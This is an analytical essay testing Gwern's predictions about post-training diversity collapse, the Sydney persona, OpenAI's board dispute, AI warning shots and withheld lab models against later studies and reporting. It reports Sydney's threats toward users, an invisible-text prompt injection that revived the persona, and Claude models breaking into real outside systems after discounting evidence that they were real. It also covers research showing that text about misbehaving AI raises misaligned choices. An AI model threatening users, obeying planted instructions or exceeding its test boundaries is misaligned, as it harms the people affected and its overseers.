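Better measurements later supported Gwern's objection. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released copies from each stage of training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and used embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. On a story-writing task, one fully trained version scored higher than the base model for variety of wording (0.80 against 0.23) but lower for variety of meaning (0.20 against 0.54), so a test of word choice alone would have missed the collapse.

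The Olmo results give less support to the claim that RLHF is the main cause. The developers trained two versions, Think and Instruct, with supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning. DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, and aims for the same optimum as RLHF with a KL penalty. The developers trained a third group, RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Karouzos and colleagues report the following changes in variety of meaning, averaged over 15 tasks, as percentages of the base model's variety.

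| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93 |

Think lost most of its variety by imitating about 2.3 million worked answers from only two other models. Instruct learned from more varied sources and lost more of its variety during DPO. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model. Still, the same method had very different effects depending on the data and on what came before it.

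RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning need not destroy variety, but it doesn't show the same for RLHF, because its rewards came from tasks such as maths and coding rather than from people choosing the poem they preferred. Its stories did no better than the base model's in head-to-head comparisons, while Think and Instruct won over 97% of theirs. Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On one set of coding problems, only 38% of the loss was a narrowing among correct answers.

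In other experiments, preference training accounted for more of the narrowing. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four further-trained versions of it. In a game of hide and seek, each model chose a hiding place, and a program that could see the model's probabilities searched the most likely one. A perfectly random player would have a net score (the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses) of about 71. The large base model scored 51, the supervised version 6, and the versions with preference training between −30 and −38. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the drop, and preference training lowered the score further.

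West and Potts also asked people to compare four-line poems on four everyday topics. The base model wrote the most original poem every time and never the most pleasant. People's overall preferences correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. This is close to what Gwern supposed about raters, but the test was small, with only five poems per model on each topic, and did not examine rhyme.

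Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF reduced variety more than supervised fine-tuning did, both among answers to one prompt and across different prompts. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a similar finding by Liu, in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower variety towards the level in its training data.

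Gwern was therefore right that preference training narrows writing, and probably right about why raters encourage it. But RLHF is one cause among several, and fine-tuning on narrow examples can narrow it as much. None of these experiments varied the tokenisation, so Gwern's full explanation for the rhyming remains a plausible guess.

### Whether the variety is lost or unused

Gwern has long argued that a dull sample shows only the minimum a model can do. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) supports this with a collection of 1.1 million poems from 16 models. Even the model with the fewest rhymes used 9,817 different rhyming pairs. But the most common 1% of pairs made up between 31% and 50% of all uses, compared with about 12% in a collection of published human poems. The human collection had only 1,442 poems, which probably exaggerates the gap, since a larger sample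 picks up more rare pairs and so raises the top 1%'s share. All 16 models had already been trained to follow instructions, so the study can't show which stage of training made them repetitive.

Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the variety by changing the prompt. Instead of requesting one joke, they asked for five, along with the probability of each. On creative writing, this increased variety by 1.6 to 2.1 times and recovered about two thirds of the base model's level. The probabilities may not matter, however. On simple questions with many possible answers, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports 78% coverage for GPT-4o with Zhang's original prompt and 93% with a plain request for all the answers, when the model could give up to 100.

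Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training cannot fix the collapse by themselves. They base this on the finding that switching off a model's written reasoning did not restore variety, but they did not test prompts that ask for several answers at once.

How similar models' answers look also depends on what they are compared with. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made the widely repeated claim that models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Its best-known example was that their metaphors for time fell into just two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the metaphors and found that they did not fall into just two clusters. They also objected that the original work had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which would make any group of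 writers look alike. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and they left open whether the hivemind is real.

### Sydney in later models

Gwern's second claim was that Bing's live search would create a feedback loop. People were posting Sydney's strangest replies online, and whenever Bing retrieved those posts, they would encourage more of the same. Gwern wrote that Bing was already retrieving the comment in which he made this argument. The chatbot's hostility to Marvin von Hagen after it found his tweet is an example of search results affecting its behaviour. Later, Cristiano Giardina put instructions in invisible text on his website "Bring Sydney Back", and when Bing read the page, the persona returned despite Microsoft's restrictions. Giardina had designed his page to revive Sydney, however, whereas Gwern's feedback loop would have had to run on ordinary posts and news stories.

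Gwern expected the effect to outlast Bing because future models would train on the articles, tweets and transcripts about Sydney. Microsoft could not remove these from the internet, even if it changed its own chatbot. He wrote that "'Sydney' is now immortal" and as real to a language model as President Biden or the Easter Bunny.

On 2 August 2024, a Twitter user called xlr8harder showed that the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B could write as Sydney, including a rant about Kevin Roose. Gwern called such samples the most striking so far. They show that the model had learned about Sydney, but a large base model can imitate almost any character if there is enough text about it. It would be more worrying if the persona appeared when nobody had asked for it. Gwern mentioned reports of this from Claude 3 Opus and Microsoft Copilot, but gave no count. Copilot is a particularly poor example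 because it was the new name for Bing Chat. Users could reportedly still reach the original Sydney model through its creative mode until August 2024, so the persona may have been there all along.

That month, Gwern forecast that Sydney would be stronger in Llama 4, because much of the original material existed only as screenshots and Llama 4 would learn from images as well as text. Anyone can test this by giving the two base models the same openings and counting the replies that resemble Sydney's. His forecast for ChatGPT and Claude is much harder to test. He expected them to contain a strong hidden Sydney, but thought bringing it out would take so much prompting that sceptics would say the prompt had created it. The sceptics might be right, and outsiders without access to the base models would struggle to tell.

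The best controlled evidence is about AI in general. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training as assistants weakened these effects but did not remove them.

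This supports the mechanism Gwern had in mind, that what a model reads about AI can change its own behaviour. But the researchers added many documents with a consistent message, while Sydney's transcripts are a tiny part of a normal training set and sit alongside articles criticising or mocking them. A general increase in bad choices is also different from the return of a particular character with its emoji, grudges and declarations of love. Testing for that would require training two models that differ only in whether their data includes the Sydney material, then comparing how they behave when nobody mentions her.

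## Reports and testimony: how AI companies behave

The evidence on Gwern's interpretations of how AI companies behave comes from staff posts, journalism and, since Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in spring 2026, sworn testimony. Experiments cannot show why Microsoft launched Sydney when it did, or whether OpenAI's chief executive deceived its board. Most of the people who supplied the evidence had an interest in how the events were portrayed.

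### Microsoft's hurry and the Indian pilot

In the Bing comment, Gwern blamed Sydney partly on pressure from Microsoft's leadership. He thought that Nadella saw a race with Google and had set a hard deadline to get Microsoft's chatbot out first. Nadella was open about the rivalry, telling The Verge at the launch, "I want people to know that we made them dance", in reference to Google. Microsoft was also competing with its partner, OpenAI. According to the Wall Street Journal report that revealed OpenAI's warning about Bing, OpenAI gave Microsoft only a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT, and Microsoft employees feared that ChatGPT would overshadow the new Bing.

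Gwern based his account of Microsoft's attitude to the failures on Parakhin's tweets. When someone showed him a successful attack on the chatbot, Parakhin wrote that the teenager in him admired it, but the manager in him worried that closing "loopholes like this" would distract the team from improvements. He described one limit on conversation length as "Not the best way—just the fastest". He also called the attacks "a genuine surprise", which Gwern mocked because users had been breaking ChatGPT in public for months. Gwern saw in these tweets a "patch mindset" from the 1990s, when software companies fixed security holes one at a time without addressing the causes.

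The tweets are more mixed than that. Parakhin said that Bing's habit of repeating the same jokes needed "thorough gradual improvement of the model itself", which is more than a patch. He also argued that the team had to learn from real users because the model it used to attack Bing was less creative than people. This is a reasonable case for testing in public, but it would be stronger if Microsoft had listened to the users it already had in India.

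Later reporting made the Indian pilot look worse. In March 2025, Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI had set up jointly to review models before release. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a similar account in The New Yorker in April 2026, drawing on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, they found that the test ran through Bing in 2022, that users did not know they were talking to GPT-4, and that OpenAI had advised against it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, treats the episode as confirmation of an anecdote already in circulation.

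If these accounts are right, GPT-4 may well have written the hostile replies that Deepa Gupta posted from India in November 2022. The complaint describes a rude and bizarre chatbot but no injury, so the skipped review matters mainly as evidence of Microsoft's habits.

The pilot supports Gwern's claim that Microsoft went ahead against advice, since the company apparently did so twice. It fits his explanation less well, because he thought the project became a rush only after ChatGPT appeared, and Gupta complained a week before that. If she was using the unapproved model, Microsoft had skipped the review before the rush began. Competition explains the date of the February launch better than it explains why Microsoft disregarded the safety board.

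### Altman, Toner and the OpenAI board

OpenAI's directors had their own grievance about India. According to Hagey, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, never mentioned the skipped review during a six-hour board meeting. An employee told a director about it in the corridor afterwards, and Farrow and Marantz identify the director as Tasha McCauley. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, announcing that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days.

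Gwern thought Altman had been manipulating the board into removing another director, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner. Her seat mattered because the board had only six members, including Altman, and four of them voted to dismiss him. If an ally of his had held Toner's seat, the vote would have been three against three.

Duhigg's December 2023 New Yorker article, which Gwern took as further confirmation, gives both sides of the dispute. Altman had approached directors one by one about replacing Toner. When they compared notes, some felt he had misrepresented colleagues as supporting the idea. A person familiar with Altman's view replied that he had been ham-fisted in trying to remove a director but had not tried to manipulate the board. Both sides therefore agree that Altman wanted Toner out but dispute whether he lied to achieve it.

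Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) describes how former directors, including Toner and McCauley, criticised Altman's honesty and integrity under oath in May 2026. Piedmont Exedra reports that on one day of the trial the jury heard from a director who had voted to fire Altman, an expert on nonprofit governance, and Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee. All three suggested that OpenAI was failing its mission.

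Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave a more specific example in a video deposition. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her saying that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Hagey had reported a matching episode a year earlier and named the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, so this was a separate case from the Indian pilot.

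Murati's testimony is first-hand, but it concerns what Altman told her about a safety review. It makes the directors' complaint more believable but doesn't show what he told them about Toner. An older New Yorker investigation comes closer to showing that. It drew on memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, who left to found Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

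In one episode that Mowshowitz reproduces, Altman told Amodei and his sister Daniela that a senior executive had accused them of plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied having said it, and Altman then denied making the claim. Altman recalls accusing the Amodeis only of "political behavior". Both this story and that of the Toner affair have Altman attributing a view to an absent colleague, but this one comes from notes kept by people who now run OpenAI's main rival.

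OpenAI's position rests largely on a review it commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. In the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board rather than to concerns about product safety, and concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report. The summary does little to contradict Gwern's reading, since directors who thought Altman had misrepresented them would naturally have stopped trusting him.

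On the stand, Altman had to answer claims that he is "a prolific liar", in the words of Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026). He defended the company's move to a for-profit structure as the only way to raise enough money, and accused Musk of wanting control of OpenAI for himself and later for his children (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The suit was about OpenAI's duties as a nonprofit, so the verdict does not settle who told the truth about Toner.

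Gwern was right that Altman tried to remove her. The charge of manipulation is probably right too, given how many former colleagues describe similar behaviour, but it depends on the word of directors who were defending their decision to fire him.

### Whether anyone recognises a warning shot

In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* (2024), Gwern uses the reaction to Sydney to argue that people who doubt that AI will deceive or escape its makers will not recognise a warning shot, such as a model that tries to deceive someone and fails. Many of them say they will take the danger seriously after one. Gwern's reason is that nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, by definition, so anyone who wants to can call it a minor bug. If something terrible did happen, people would call it a disaster. Gwern concludes that a warning shot is just an event that convinces people, and that nobody can identify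 one beforehand.

Gwern's main example is Sydney, whose threats to report users to the police were funny because it couldn't carry them out. Microsoft patched the chatbot, people set its outbursts to music, and the next Sydney-like persona no longer seemed new. Gwern compares this to the "normalization of deviance" that investigators find behind industrial accidents. Each near miss does no damage, so staff conclude that the risk was exaggerated and carry on.

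Gwern found another example in a post by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, whose young children had tried to trick him at hide-and-seek, but his daughter whispered her instructions loudly enough for him to hear. Ng concluded that if AI learned to deceive people deliberately, we would see it coming "from far away" and have plenty of time to stop it. Gwern answers that clumsy deceit in small children is charming because nearly all of them grow into decent adults, and we have no such assurance about AI.

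A commenter objected that accidents sometimes change policy. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 transformed American nuclear regulation. The Chicago Tylenol murders killed seven people and led to tamper-evident packaging. The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to a new government department and invasions. Italy's COVID outbreak in early 2020 helped trigger lockdowns elsewhere. The commenter thought an AI incident would probably provoke a forceful response if it did major damage, became widely known, was clearly traceable to AI and came early enough to leave time to respond.

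Gwern replied by listing similar events that changed little. Nobody died at Three Mile Island, and at least eight other nuclear accidents were worse. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed almost as many people as the Tylenol poisoner, and an American cult poisoned more than 700 people with little consequence. The first attack on the World Trade Center led to no invasion. COVID later killed far more people than it had in Italy that spring, while governments did less. Gwern concluded that the famous cases had become well known for accidental reasons, and that people labelled them warnings afterwards.

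The commenter agreed that he had underestimated how far people define warning shots after the fact, and that his examples shared no features that set them apart from forgotten accidents. He did not withdraw the prediction about a major AI disaster. Another commenter still expected a disaster large enough to force politicians to act, but added that they might draw the wrong lesson. If a hacker group used an AI to do a trillion dollars of damage, for example, the public might see it as a problem with terrorism or cybersecurity rather than AI.

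Gwern's comparisons show that the size of an accident is a poor predictor of the response, but they do not support his stronger claim that there will be no warning shots. If responses depend partly on luck, more incidents make it more likely that one will provoke serious action. For example, if each of twenty independent incidents has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Gwern's best reply is that the incidents are not independent, because each harmless one makes people less likely to worry about the next. The disagreement is about whether repeated incidents make people less complacent or more so.

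*Warning shots for AI existential risk* avoids the circular definition by separating the incident from society's response. Its argument starts from the gap between the small harms AI causes now and the much larger ones AI's critics fear. That gap is a large part of why many people are still waiting for more evidence.

Events in the summer of 2026 were a good test of Gwern's expectations about warning shots. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models. Anthropic judged its own models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real.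 But the configuration error also gave everyone something easy to fix, as Gwern had expected.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. If so, the break-ins were not the warning shot that caused the delay, although several incidents together could still have shifted opinion inside the company. So far this fits Gwern's argument fairly well. Companies took the incidents seriously enough to investigate and disclose them, but the clearest slowdown was, by Amodei's account, not a response to any of them.

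### Models that labs keep for themselves

In January 2025, Gwern suggested that outsiders might never see some of the most important models. The comment, which Willison (2025) quoted on 16 January, was about OpenAI's o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and o3, a stronger successor that OpenAI had announced the previous December. Gwern argued that much of the point of o1 was "to generate training data for the next model".

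Developers start with problems whose answers can be checked, such as maths or programming exercises. The model searches for solutions by attempting each problem many times. A checker throws out the attempts that end in a wrong answer, and the developers can edit the rest to remove dead ends. They then train a new model on the cleaned-up solutions. This is distillation, in which the teacher is the old model plus its searching. The new model learns to go more directly to answers that the old one found by trial and error, and can then search on harder problems.

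Suppose a model needs 1,000 attempts on average to produce one usable solution to a problem. If training on such solutions cuts that to about ten for the next model, the lab can spend the saved computing power elsewhere. Gwern thought that developers should at first accept any route to the right answer, however rambling, because they might get no usable solutions if they also demanded a flawless formal proof. They could ask for shorter or more rigorous solutions later.

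Searching for longer with the same model brings diminishing returns. Gwern cited Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), in which extra search improved play by less and less, so further progress needed a better model. A lab would therefore have good reason to use its computing power for the loop instead of for customers. If an ability costs 1,000 times too much to sell today, the lab can keep training until a distilled model offers it cheaply. Gwern was mildly surprised that OpenAI had bothered to release o1-pro, the most expensive version.

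One commenter asked where the feedback would come from. The rules of Go determine who has won, but nothing similar can grade a book summary or a proof written in English. A slightly unreliable checker does a lot of damage when good answers are rare. If a fraction p of attempts are correct, and the checker passes all of those along with a fraction f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

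p / (p + f · (1 − p))

With p at 0.1% and f at 1%, only about 9% of the accepted answers are correct, so the next model trains mostly on mistakes.

The same commenter suspected that o1 depended on questions and answers written by people, and argued that such training would never solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, if it lay far beyond what people could annotate. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The commenter's example no longer holds, but the objection still applies to tasks such as summarising a book, because a computer can't check a summary in the same way that it could check every step of the proof.

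Gwern had similar doubts. He wrote that skill at coding does not make a model good at booking plane tickets, and that a proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it is worth proving. Some readers still took his comment as an announcement that OpenAI was close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Gwern edited the comment to say he did not believe OpenAI had achieved AGI or was about to. He was trying to work out why its staff sounded so optimistic, and he thought o1's method might turn out to be, like RLHF, "one weird trick" that raises test scores once.

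Gwern's example of a withheld model was weak. He wrote that Anthropic had apparently withheld a large model, "Claude-3.6-opus", and distilled it into Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a nickname for the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Later in January 2025, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that 3.5 Sonnet was "not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model". This denial may not cover the update, because Anthropic used the name 3.5 Sonnet for both versions and Amodei dated the training to nine to twelve months earlier, which fits the original better. But Amodei was in a position to know, and Gwern gave no source.

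Google provides a better example of distillation. It announced in May 2024 that it had trained the cheap Gemini 1.5 Flash on the outputs of the larger 1.5 Pro. But the public could use 1.5 Pro too, so this does not show that labs withhold the teacher model. OpenAI also released o3 in April 2025.

By 2026, labs were openly holding back stronger models. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing its hacking ability. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. That month, Amodei also announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improved.

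Gwern thus predicted the outcome, but the companies give a different reason for it. If computing costs were the main obstacle, a lab would release a model's abilities once it had a cheap enough version, whereas a lab worried mainly about misuse would wait for safeguards. Anthropic's behaviour looks more like the second, because in June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which makes little sense if the purpose of keeping the model is to start training its successor.

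A lab can have both motives, because it can withhold a model for safety and use it internally in the meantime. The best test of Gwern's explanation would be to compare how much computing power each lab gives to customers with how much it uses to produce training data.
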